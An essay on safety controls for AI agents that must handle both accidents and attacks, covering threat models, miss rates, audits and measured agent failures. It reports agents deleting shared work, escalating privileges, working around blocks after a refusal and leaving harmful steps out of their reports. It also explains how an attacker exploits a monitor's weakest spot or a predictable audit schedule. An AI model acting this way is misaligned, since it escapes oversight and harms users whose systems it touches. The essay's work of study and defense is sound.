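# Designing safety controls that must handle both accidental and adversarial AI failures

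## Accidents, attacks and the cases between them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. These actions change things outside the conversation, so the people who deploy agents add controls. A control is anything other than the model's own good behavior that prevents, detects or limits harm from its actions, such as a permission prompt, a backup, a restricted password, or a second model that checks each command before it runs. Engineers have long protected software against both breakdowns and intruders, mostly in separate departments. The two jobs are hard to separate for agents, because an agent can do the same damage by accident or because an outsider, or conceivably the model itself, intended it. Designers therefore have to ask whether a control built for one of these cases also works in the other.

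### One deleted branch, four causes

Programmers often keep shared code in git, a system that calls each separate line of work a "branch". A remote branch sits on a server that a whole team may use, so deleting one can erase colleagues' work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has mistakenly deleted remote branches inside the company. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, describes a version of the incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

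The same post contains a threat model, a list of the dangers the designers had in mind. It gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, any of which could lead to this deletion. An overeager agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve, in this case by judging the old branches on the server to be clutter too. An agent making an honest mistake is wrong about what its action will affect, and takes the team's branch for its own. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output, and the agent reads them and deletes the branch on the outsider's behalf. A misaligned model deletes the branch in pursuit of a goal of its own. Anthropic writes of misaligned models, "We don't currently see this in practice", and adds that it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

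The same command reaches the server in all four stories, so someone reading only a log of commands could not tell them apart. Overeager behavior and honest mistakes are accidental failures, in which neither the model nor anyone else intended the harm. Prompt injection and misalignment can produce adversarial failures, in which an outsider or the model chooses the harm while taking the controls into account.

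Anthropic concludes that the defense is to block the action, whatever its cause. Its engineers tuned their automated check to overeager behavior and honest mistakes, because they had real examples of those. Blocking a deletion prevents it regardless of the cause, but the check may not recognize dangerous actions equally often under all four causes. This now matters a good deal because, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its plans have used the check in place of routine permission prompts since August 14.

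The four causes also overlap more than the list suggests. Anthropic attributes the deleted branches to "a misinterpreted instruction" and classifies the incident as overeagerness. But a model that misreads an instruction also has a false belief, though about the request rather than the branch, so the deletion could equally be called an honest mistake.

Researchers who measure overeager behavior have had to draw the line somewhere. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, put it at what a reasonable user would expect: the overeager agent takes surprising, sometimes reckless actions beyond that point while still pursuing the user's goals. This separates it from scheming, where a misaligned model hides its aims from the people who oversee it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, treat the matter as one of authorization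 and give a formal definition. In slightly simplified notation, an action *a* is overeager when

*a* ∉ *A* and (Δ*W* ≠ ∅ or Δ*R* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅).

Here *A* is the set of actions that the user's prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly; Δ*W* is whatever the action changes; Δ*R* is whatever it reads; and *S* is a list of sensitive places, such as stored keys, fixed in advance. An unauthorized action therefore counts if it changes anything or reads something on the list. The running example is a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, and one is an old-looking backup with the only copy of a system's production credentials. Three of the four agent products shown did the tidying but also deleted the backup.

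The formula does not include beliefs or motives. An agent that deletes a colleague's branch believing the branch is its own therefore counts as overeager here, but as honestly mistaken under the threat model. This is a sensible choice for a benchmark, which has access to files but not to intentions. However, a measured rate of "overeager" actions may include some honest mistakes.

### What the model knew

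A year earlier, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had divided the risks differently in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which covers future systems that match or exceed nearly all skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. They distinguish four areas of risk. In misuse, a user deliberately employs the system to cause harm that the developer did not intend. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes such harm. In mistakes, the system causes harm without realizing it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. Risks are grouped by the remedies they need, which depend heavily on who the adversary is. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, and there is none in the other two areas. Shah and colleagues warn that the areas overlap and do not cover every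 risk.

Of the possible causes of the deleted branch, an honest mistake falls under mistakes and a misaligned model under misalignment. Prompt injection is closest to misuse, although the person who plants the text is usually not the user. How to classify overeager behavior depends on what it means for a model to "know" that it is doing harm, and Shah and colleagues offer an exact test for this. They call behavior misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons that the system designers would not endorse". A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, which means that some trace of it must exist in the system or in the way it was trained. The model need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. In their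 example, an AI that has not been told its user is at a funeral tells a joke about death that would normally be funny. Harm of that kind is a mistake, provided that the user did not ask for it and that it came from a fairly short run of outputs.

If an agent deletes a shared branch and nothing in its training or session indicated that the branch was shared, the deletion was a mistake. It is closer to misalignment if the agent had just read a listing that showed recent work by three other people, because the agent then had the relevant information. This is true even if it never mentioned that information and was only trying to tidy the repository.

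Evidence from 2026 suggests that this second situation occurs. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that analyses of its internals indicate it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. Such an act would count as overeager behavior under the March threat model, but it looks like misalignment by the DeepMind test. This is partly because "misaligned" can describe an action or a goal. In an April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied the word to actions. It did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but it had observed a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. The March statement concerns a model with a goal of its own, so it does not contradict these later reports.

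A later Anthropic investigation of models that took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises shows how hard it can be to classify a single case. In one transcript, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, which suggests an honest mistake. But the environment offered clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with its knowing this. When the investigators edited the transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real-world harm. Anthropic judged the actions in these incidents misaligned but narrow in scope, since the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises. Edits like this one can help test whether a false belief caused a behavior, because a behavior that continues after the belief is corrected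 probably had another cause.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind divide AI risks into four kinds and leave one of them, mistakes, to ordinary safety engineering. They also set structural risks aside, but because these often call for new norms and institutions. They expect standard practices such as testing to work about as well for AI systems' mistakes as for people's. They also mention using more capable models, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, verifying actions with "shields" before they take effect, and deploying in stages. They consider only harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, so their decision to set mistakes aside offers little guidance on everyday losses such as a deleted code branch.

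They also make an argument that matters well below that bar: defenders who already have to expect adversaries design their defenses to withstand deliberate action, so those defenses should be enough to prevent harm from mistakes. Anthropic reasons in the opposite direction about auto mode, that a check tuned on accidents could also protect against attacks.

Security measures don't necessarily prevent accidents, and can make them more likely. *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* (Asplund, McDermid and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from ship design involving cyber-physical systems (CPS), in which computers control machinery. Security engineers on one vessel found unsecured access to a function that made the engines temporarily more efficient but reduced their long-term reliability. They proposed a user name and password, with a lockout after repeated wrong entries. Safety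 engineers objected that the crew would need the function in highly stressful moments, and that a crew member unable to use it could put lives at risk. The two groups settled on a physical lock on the door of the room, a weaker barrier against intruders than the password, and accepted that they would no longer be able to tell who had used the function.

### Three disciplines and their assumptions

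Disagreements of this sort arise partly because safety and security engineers are trained to make different assumptions before they measure anything. Asplund and colleagues describe safety engineers as emphasizing accidental hazards and security engineers as emphasizing malicious attacks.

Reliability engineers hold the conditions of use fixed, or at least the range over which they vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run the same task several times, make tools time out, rearrange the fields in a data file and reword the instructions, all of which happen in normal use without anyone intending harm. They limit their scope to "natural variation and incidental faults" and leave out adversarial attacks. Reliability engineers estimate how often a system fails and how badly. In the classical formula, which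 Rabanser and colleagues adopt for their safety measure, risk is the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Engineers then promise a bound on failure. American aviation regulators, for instance, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Such a promise makes sense only if future faults resemble past ones, as with turbulence, which does not change when a wing is strengthened.

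Attackers innovate, adapt and use attacks that no historical record contains, as Asplund and colleagues point out, so a count of past attacks is a poor guide to the probability of the next one. Security engineers therefore work from a fixed description of the opponent's identity, access and goals. In the ship engineers' scheme, opponents range from a lone outsider through trusted insiders and competitors to a nation state. The engineers then estimate how hard it would be for that opponent to succeed, using expert judgment or a red team, people who attack a system in order to test it. Shah and colleagues recommend giving the red team advantages such as full knowledge of the defenses, to compensate for the greater effort a real attacker might make. They say red teaming can show how difficult an attack is, but concede that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk. The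 resulting assurance is that an opponent of the described strength should not get through, or at least not easily. It does not cover stronger opponents.

AI control, as Shah and colleagues use the term, assumes that the model itself may be an adversary. Practitioners treat it as an untrusted insider, take its access as fixed, and estimate how much harm it could do despite monitoring. They aim to be able to promise that even a misaligned model would not cause severe harm.

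The contrast between accidents and attacks is not quite as sharp as these descriptions suggest. Asplund and colleagues note that historical data are often inadequate for assessing the risk of accidents too, because circumstances in complex systems can combine unexpectedly and an unreleased design has no history. An agent running on a new model similarly has little history.

### Where an older taxonomy runs out

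Computer scientists tried to give the two traditions a shared vocabulary long before there were AI agents. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as a departure from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. They classify faults by eight two-way distinctions, including whether a fault arises in development or in use and whether it originates inside or outside the system. Of the 256 combinations these would give, they consider 31 likely.

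For agents, the useful part of Avižienis and colleagues' work is how it classifies faults that people cause. They first divide these faults by objective, and call a fault malicious if somebody introduced it to do harm. They then divide nonmalicious faults by intent. Nondeliberate faults, which they call mistakes, are unintended actions that the person is not aware of. Deliberate faults, which they call bad decisions, are actions that the person intended but that were wrong. They also divide faults by capability, to separate accidents from incompetence.

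An honest mistake is a nondeliberate fault, assuming the agent did not know that the branch it deleted was shared. Prompt injection involves two faults. The planted text is a malicious external fault, but the taxonomy also requires a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. Here the vulnerability is the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads, which may have been introduced without malice. The misaligned model is harder to classify. It behaves like an intruder, a term that Avižienis and colleagues define broadly enough to include other systems and corrupt insiders. But its behavior may originate in a training process whose designers meant no harm, which would make it a nonmalicious development fault.

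Overeager behavior fits these categories worst. The most obvious category for it is bad decisions, whose description matches in one respect. It includes operators who act to overcome an unforeseen situation, or who break a procedure on purpose without realizing the damage that could follow. One action that Anthropic reports blocking seems to be an example. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude deliberately tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, without intending harm.

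Avižienis and colleagues assume in their taxonomy that whoever makes a bad decision does not recognize it as a fault at the time, but the June finding about Claude Mythos 5 suggests that an agent sometimes does recognize that it is overstepping. Incompetence doesn't explain much either, since the agent often completes the task. The problem is that the agent does something it isn't authorized to do. The taxonomy places operators who exceed their rights under intrusion attempts, among the malicious faults, but an overeager agent exceeds its rights without malice.

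Telling these cases apart is also difficult in practice. Avižienis and colleagues expect that it will take a board of inquiry or a court to separate an accident from incompetence after a serious loss. A control has perhaps a second to decide whether to let a command run, with access only to the command and some of what led up to it. Some safety engineers, including Nancy Leveson, hold that intent matters little for preventing losses anyway.

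### Counting what a control gets wrong

Whatever the cause of an action, a control that blocks or allows it can be wrong in two ways. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. The false alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful (the numbers are invented):

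| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The control misses 10 of 100 harmful actions, a miss rate of 10%, and blocks 99 of 9,900 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 1%. More than half of its 189 blocks are still false alarms, because harmless actions are so much more common. Anthropic notes that a stricter check misses fewer harmful actions but interrupts more often.

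The table does not show why the 100 harmful actions happened. If 95 were accidents and five were attacks, and all five attacks were among the ten misses, then the control missed about 5% of the accidents and every attack, while its overall miss rate was still 10%. Without attacks in the sample, the same control would have had a miss rate of about 5%, and the test would have provided no evidence of how it handles attacks. Anthropic reports separate miss rates for real overeager actions and for synthetic attempts to send data out of a system.

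## Why a control performs differently against chance and against choice

A control can stop almost every accident and still fail against most attacks, even if it responds to the same action in the same way whatever the cause. Accidents produce some kinds of harmful action often and others rarely, and these frequencies don't depend on what the control catches. An attacker who knows which kind the control is least likely to stop can use that kind every time.

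### The average and the maximum

To put this in numbers, sort harmful actions into types, such as deleting a shared branch or publishing a private file. Let *q*ᵢ be the share of accidents that belong to type *i*, so that the shares add up to 1, and let *m*ᵢ be the control's miss rate for that type. Over many accidents, the share that gets through is the average of the miss rates, weighted by how common each type is:

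accidental miss rate = Σ *q*ᵢ*m*ᵢ.

Now take an attacker who knows every *m*ᵢ, can carry out any of the types, and would be equally satisfied with any of them. This attacker picks the type with the highest miss rate:

informed attacker's success rate = max *m*ᵢ.

A control might miss one type of failure 60% of the time and every other type 1% of the time. If that type makes up 1% of accidents, the control misses 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.6%, of accidents, while the informed attacker succeeds 60% of the time by choosing that type. The table compares this control with three modified versions (all the numbers are invented).

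| | Miss rate, rare type | Miss rate, other types | Accidents let through | Informed attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original control | 60% | 1% | 1.6% | 60% |
| Stricter on common types | 60% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 60% |
| Stricter on the rare type | 30% | 1% | 1.3% | 30% |
| Equal on all types | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A team that measures only accidents would make the control stricter on the common types, which does nothing to stop the attacker. A team that thinks only about the attacker would make the control equally strict on all types. That cuts the attacker's success to a sixth, but accidents get through about six times as often. Improving the control on the rare type without loosening it on the others would help against both. Designers face a trade-off when a limited resource, such as users' patience with false alarms, means that being stricter on one type requires being more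 lenient on the others.

If every harmful action is equally bad, the equal control is better than the original only when informed attackers make more than about 14% of the harmful attempts. Below that share, the original lets fewer harmful actions through.

The two rates are equal when the control misses every type equally often. The average can never be higher than the maximum, so any limit on the informed attacker's success also limits accidents. This is the arithmetic behind the argument by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind that defenses built for adversaries should also be enough for mistakes. The limit on accidents may be loose, though. The equal control keeps accidents to 10%, but the original kept them to 1.6%.

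Reasoning from accidents to attacks is less secure. Since *q*ᵢ*m*ᵢ is one of the terms that add up to the accidental miss rate, *m*ᵢ can be at most that rate divided by *q*ᵢ. With an accidental miss rate of 1.6%, a type that makes up half of all accidents has a miss rate of at most 3.2%. For a type that makes up 1% of accidents, the upper bound is about 160%, so it doesn't constrain the miss rate. Anthropic's hope that a check tuned on accidents will also stop attacks is therefore reasonable for attacks that resemble common accidents. Good results on accidents are very weak evidence about attacks that resemble rare accidents, and no evidence about types that accidents never produce.

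### Checksums and authentication codes

Data transmission is a real case where engineers can calculate both rates. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) detects messages that noise has corrupted on the way. The sender treats the message as a polynomial, divides it by a fixed, published polynomial, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. A 32-bit remainder has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a thoroughly scrambled message will match by chance about once in 4.3 billion cases.

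Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015), in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain that this figure depends on the assumption that noise flips bits at random and independently. Every code has some patterns of flipped bits that it cannot detect, and a hardware fault might produce one of them repeatedly. In the terms used above, each pattern is a type, and its miss rate is either 0% or 100%. The average miss rate is tiny because undetectable patterns are a tiny share of all patterns, but the maximum is 100%.

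Anyone who deliberately replaces a message can get it past a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) undetected. The polynomial is public, so they can compute the correct remainder for the new message and attach it. *A Note on the Fragility of the "Michael" Message Integrity Code* (Wool, 2004) recounts that the first security protocol for Wi-Fi relied on a 32-bit CRC to detect altered messages, and that this protection proved completely insecure even though the protocol also encrypted the messages.

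The remedy is a message authentication code, a check value that only someone with a secret key can compute. Krawczyk (1994), in *LFSR-based Hashing and Authentication*, showed how to turn the CRC itself into one. The sender and receiver secretly pick the dividing polynomial at random from those that have no smaller factors, and they encrypt each remainder before sending it. For a message of *L* bits and a remainder of *n* bits, an attacker who alters one message then goes undetected with a probability of at most

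(*L* + *n*) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

An altered message passes only if the secret polynomial divides a polynomial determined by the attacker's changes. That polynomial has at most (*L* + *n*)/*n* factors of the right size, while the sender and receiver chose the secret one from more than 2ⁿ⁻¹/*n* candidates. Dividing the first number by the second gives the bound on the probability that an altered message passes. With a 64-bit remainder and a message of a billion bits, it is below one in a billion.

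This bound is still a maximum over everything the attacker might do, but the probability now comes from the defender's choice of key. For any given key, some alterations would pass with certainty, but the attacker doesn't know which. Random noise doesn't depend on the key, so the code stops noise as well as attacks. In effect, the key gives every alteration a similarly small miss rate, so the average and the maximum agree.

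A key alone is not enough. Krawczyk notes that an earlier form of the calculation, which lacks one multiplication, fails against an attacker every time, even with perfect encryption. Wool found a weakness in one of the keyed codes that engineers had designed to repair Wi-Fi.

Detecting accidental errors and resisting attackers can conflict, but one code can do both. Mazzini, Favaro and colleagues (2014), in *Security and Safety Modelling in Embedded Systems*, therefore go too far when they write that a very good error detection code "cannot be very secure at the same time". They reason that error detection codes keep valid messages as different from one another as possible, while encryption spreads them evenly over all possible values. Ordinary codes do show some conflict. A 32-bit CRC with a well-chosen polynomial is certain to detect any burst of errors up to 32 bits long, whereas a general-purpose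 keyed code of the same size has a one-in-4.3-billion chance of missing one. But Krawczyk's version of the CRC keeps the guarantee for bursts and also resists attackers.

Controls on agents have no real equivalent of this key. A receiver only has to check whether a message is the one the sender sent, and that question has an exact answer. A check on an agent's commands has to distinguish a harmful deletion from a harmless one, and its errors follow patterns that an attacker may be able to learn.

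*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) gives the best-known description of the difference between designing against chance and designing against an opponent. Ordinary engineers program Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by chance. Designers of cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages by which computers identify one another, have to assume that an opponent controls the network, so they program Satan's computer, which may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". These protocols consist of perhaps two to five messages, yet one serious flaw went unnoticed for twelve years and another, in a protocol Needham had helped design, for seventeen. Normal use did not reveal these flaws, presumably because chance almost never produces the exact sequence of messages that exposes them.

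Surveys of banking systems and utility meters found that most security failures came from people exploiting plain blunders in design and management. In one prepaid electricity system, the designers protected one part of the data on a token but left another part open, which let attackers get nearly free electricity. A random fault would seldom have altered the unprotected data in a way that benefited anyone.

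### Random audits

Some controls look at only a sample of what an agent does, because review takes time. Suppose that a reviewer examines a random 5% of an agent's actions after the fact and recognizes every harmful one. The miss rate is then 95% for every type, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing among types. The audit still works far better against errors, because errors tend to recur. If an agent has misunderstood something and repeats the same harmful action *n* times, a reviewer who samples a share *s* of actions sees at least one of them with probability

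1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

Reviewing a random 5% sample of actions gives about a 95% chance of catching a failure at least once if it occurs sixty times. If an attacker needs only one decisive act, the chance of catching it is 5%.

On average the reviewer first catches a recurring error at its twentieth occurrence, so an audit suits errors whose early occurrences do little damage. The formula also assumes that the reviewer can recognize the error. If they randomly miss a fifth of the harmful actions they review, the chance of catching the error within sixty repetitions only falls to about 91%. But if they don't know that this kind of action is harmful, they will pass it every time, however often it recurs.

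An attack that takes many steps has no such advantage. Sixty small unauthorized transfers carry the same 95% risk of discovery as sixty mistaken ones. An attacker who can move the money in a single transfer will prefer to, so reviewers may want to sample more heavily as the stakes rise and examine every action that could do serious harm in one step. They also need to keep the sample unpredictable. A reviewer who checks every twentieth action will catch most recurring errors as well as one who samples at random, but an attacker who knows the schedule can avoid review.

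### Agents that try again

An agent that intends no harm can also get past a control by persistence. When the control blocks an action, the agent often treats this as an obstacle to its task and tries again. If the control misses each harmful try with probability *m*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ.

A miss rate of 10% becomes 27% over three tries, which is a realistic number of tries. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer's interface, gives the agent feedback after a block and lets it revise its proposal twice, so the guardrail judges up to three proposals at each step.

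Designers permit retries because controls also block harmless actions. If the false alarm rate is 10% and the tries are again independent, a harmless action has a 0.1% chance of being blocked on all three tries, compared with 10% on a single try. Retries therefore lower false alarms and raise misses, much as a more lenient threshold would.

Real tries are not independent, however, and the dependence can help or hinder the agent. At one extreme, the agent resubmits the same command to a check that follows fixed rules. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents such a check, which compares each proposed action with a formally written policy. It gives the same answer to the same action as long as the relevant records and history haven't changed, so repetition alone gains the agent nothing and the chance of a miss stays at *m*. Agents do sometimes repeat blocked actions, though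 the paper found that they did so less when the refusal came with the violated rule and a hint than when it came alone.

Differences between tasks have a similar, weaker effect. Suppose a control never misses harmful actions in half of all tasks and misses 20% of them in the other half. Its average miss rate is 10%, but over three tries at the same task the chance of at least one miss is 24%, slightly less than the formula gives, because trying again never helps in half of the tasks.

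The formula errs in the other direction when the agent changes its approach. Lim and Neo describe an agent that met a write-protected file and tried one way around the protection after another as each one failed. An agent that behaves like this searches through the types of action until it reaches one that the control misses. The original control in the first example has an accidental miss rate of 1.6%, so three independent tries would give a 5% chance of a miss. But suppose the agent first tries a common type, which the control misses 1% of the time, and after a refusal happens to switch to the rare type, which it misses 60% of the time. The chance of a miss is then 60% after only two tries. That is about the same as for the informed attacker, although the agent knew nothing about the control's weaknesses and was only trying to finish its task.

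*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) argues that coding agents find ways to work around fixed rules, and that it doesn't matter whether their intent is good or malicious. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording of a refusal can influence what an agent tries next, even when everyone involved is honest. In the paper's tests, a defense that included a record of the effects already refused stopped this problem.

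A more cautious calculation does not assume that the tries are independent. If the control misses each try with probability at most *m*, whatever happened on earlier tries, then the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is at most *km*, or 30% for three tries at 10%. Krawczyk gives the same kind of bound for an attacker who alters *k* messages. To use this bound, designers need the miss rate for the worst type the agent might switch to, because the average rate for accidents does not limit the miss rate after a refusal.

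### Attackers who know less

The maximum applies to an attacker who knows every miss rate, and real attackers often know much less. Suppose the control misses each of nine types 1% of the time and a tenth type 60% of the time. An attacker who has one attempt and picks a type at random succeeds 6.9% of the time, while one who can try all ten in turn succeeds about 63% of the time. Keeping the details of a control secret therefore helps most against attackers who get few attempts and see little of the results.

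An attacker may also know something that the designers don't. The maximum covers only the types on the designers' list. Anderson and Needham warn that although designers can always check for familiar errors, someone occasionally finds a new one, and the calculated maximum is then too low.

An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible will choose the type with the largest *m*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, where *h*ᵢ is the harm that type *i* does. A control that misses 60% of actions costing $1,000 each allows an expected loss of $600 per attempt, while one that misses 1% of actions costing $1 million each allows $10,000. In this case, designers should make the control strictest where the harm is greatest instead of making the miss rates equal.

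### When the probability of an attack depends on the defense

Adding harm to the model produces a formula that risk analysts have long used. The expected loss from accidents of type *i* is proportional to *q*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ is how often the accident happens, *m*ᵢ is how often the control misses it, and *h*ᵢ is how much harm it does. The US Department of Homeland Security applied the same formula to terrorism, calling it "threat × vulnerability × consequence". Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that this can give ambiguous or mistaken results, partly because the three factors may be correlated and because an intelligent opponent adapts to what the defender does. The probability of an attack therefore depends on the defense, so analysts can't estimate it first as a fixed number and then multiply.

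*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) develops this argument with small invented cases. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem too unlikely to work. The attacker picks the middle one, so the attacks the experts ranked most likely never happen.

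Another case shows that secrecy does not solve the problem. Everyone knows that attack A would succeed with probability 30% and attack B with probability 60%, and that the attacker can carry out only one. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce this to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for each. If the attacker's research can only shift the estimates slightly, the attacker will choose B, and the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, the defender should divide the effort. There is a 40% chance that B would not work, in which case the attacker turns to A. Dividing the effort then saves 576,000 lives on average, while concentrating on B saves 540,000. The best defense thus depends on what the attacker can find out, which the product formula does not include.

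Records of past attacks can mislead as well. Brown and Cox invent the following history of successful attempts:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A has the higher total only because skilled attackers mostly chose it. Each group does nearly twice as well with B. A defender who sees only the totals will think A is the weak point and strengthen the defenses there, which makes attackers more successful if it drives them to B.

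The 14% threshold in the first example is open to the same objection. It treats the share of attacks as given, but a control that lets through 60% of informed attackers may attract more of them than one that lets through 10%. Cox instead recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defense and then picks the defense for which that response does the least damage. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox suggest listing the attack probabilities consistent with the evidence and minimizing the worst expected loss among them. If the defender can rule nothing out, this method gives the informed attacker's maximum. Better information about attackers shortens the list and allows a less cautious design.

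Barry Ezell, a coauthor of the work that Brown and Cox were criticizing, objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that lessons from toy examples would scale to real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but counterexamples cannot show how often the formula misleads in practice. They also accept that conventional risk assessment suits natural hazards and engineered systems, where no adversary does research before a failure. For an agent's honest mistakes, then, multiplying frequency, miss rate and harm still gives a sensible estimate, provided that the agent's tasks and its behavior after a refusal have changed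 little since they were measured.

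## How AI agents fail in tests and in use

Estimating losses from accidents requires measuring how often agents fail and what they do when they fail. Several groups published such measurements in 2026, most of them for agents that faced no attacker. Accidents often look more like the work of an intruder than like the slips designers might expect, such as a wrong file name or a misread instruction.

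### What agents do about ordinary errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents mundane requests, such as summarizing a file in two sentences or reporting the main findings of a dataset at a web address. The agents worked in isolated environments that simulated an everyday error but otherwise left them free to act. The paper defines an "accidental meltdown" as unsafe or harmful behavior in response to such an error, with no adversary involved.

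The main experiment used eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in four agent products. A smaller pilot ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Across 2,000 runs with an error, 64.9% included at least one behavior that the graders rated as medium or high severity, and those runs averaged two such behaviors each. The rate depended heavily on the error. The table leaves out the 80 pilot runs, 53 of which had meltdowns.

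| Error | Runs | Runs with a meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| Website refuses because of too many requests | 180 | 91.7% |
| File that only an administrator may open | 180 | 89.4% |
| File missing | 180 | 80.6% |
| No permission to read the file | 180 | 80.0% |
| Web page not found | 840 | 69.5% |
| Web page arrives without the part requested | 180 | 14.4% |
| Script needs software that doesn't exist | 180 | 10.6% |

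For comparison, the agents also did the same tasks without the errors. In 406 successful runs without the errors, the graders found three unsafe behaviors, one of medium severity and none of high severity. The rate of harmful steps per 1,000 was 0.41 without the errors and 66.8 with them.

Jha and colleagues sorted what they saw into 13 behaviors in five groups. Some agents overreached by searching or probing places the task did not involve. Some contacted third parties without permission. Others weakened or bypassed security barriers, obtained or disclosed protected information, or gave a misleading account of the outcome. The 13 behaviors do not include deleting files or databases, although deletions have caused some of the best-known accidents with agents.

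Several of these behaviors are ones that security teams associate with intruders. An intruder typically begins with reconnaissance, which means exploring a system to learn what is there and how its owner protects it, and then tries privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights than the account is supposed to have. When GPT-5 met a file that only an administrator could open, it planned, tried or managed to use elevated rights in 44 of 72 runs. When a web page was missing, one of the four products probed the web broadly for it in 83 of 120 runs. In another run, an agent that a website kept refusing searched more and more widely until it found the owner's résumé, took an email address from it and sent the owner an unsolicited request for the data. (The email tool was a simulation, so nobody received the message.)

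While the study was being prepared, an agent accidentally set off monitoring meant to catch attackers. It was looking for a missing text file on a researcher's website and went on to read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One file contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, as they were designed to, and the matter eventually reached the university administration and campus security.

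GPT-5 had meltdowns at every level of reasoning effort, and at higher levels it generally made more attempts to bypass access restrictions, escalate privileges or weaken the security of a connection. Five of the 13 behaviors also became more common with each step from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and with model size within the GPT-5.4 family. Jha and colleagues think the skills that let a stronger model overcome obstacles also let it find unsafe ways around them, but they caution that they ran too few tests outside GPT-5 to be sure.

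The agents left about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviors out of their final reports to the user. Many of these behaviors failed, but the agents also left out 41% of those that succeeded.

### How firm the 64.9% is

The 64.9% figure depends on what counts as unsafe, because it includes both behavior that would alarm any system owner and behavior that some users would have approved if the agent had asked. In the runs where the agent lacked permission to read a file, for example, the user had asked for the contents and administrator rights were available without a password, so some users would have wanted the agent to go ahead. A broad enough search of web archives for a missing page can also count as reconnaissance, although a conscientious human assistant might do the same.

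The measured meltdown rate also depends on the grader. GPT-5.4 mini, a language model, labeled the runs. In a sample of 260, human experts agreed with 96.5% of its labels for type of behavior and 89.2% of its severity ratings. But when Jha and colleagues gave 150 of the runs with meltdowns to a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, it confirmed the meltdown in only 82% of them. If the same share held for the whole set, the rate would fall to about 53%, unless Gemini also found meltdowns in runs that GPT-5.4 mini had passed.

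The comparison runs probably make the error-free condition look somewhat better than it is, because the agent succeeded in all 406 of them. An agent that gets stuck without any simulated error might behave much like one that meets an error. This bias is far too small to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

### Recovering from an error and recovering safely

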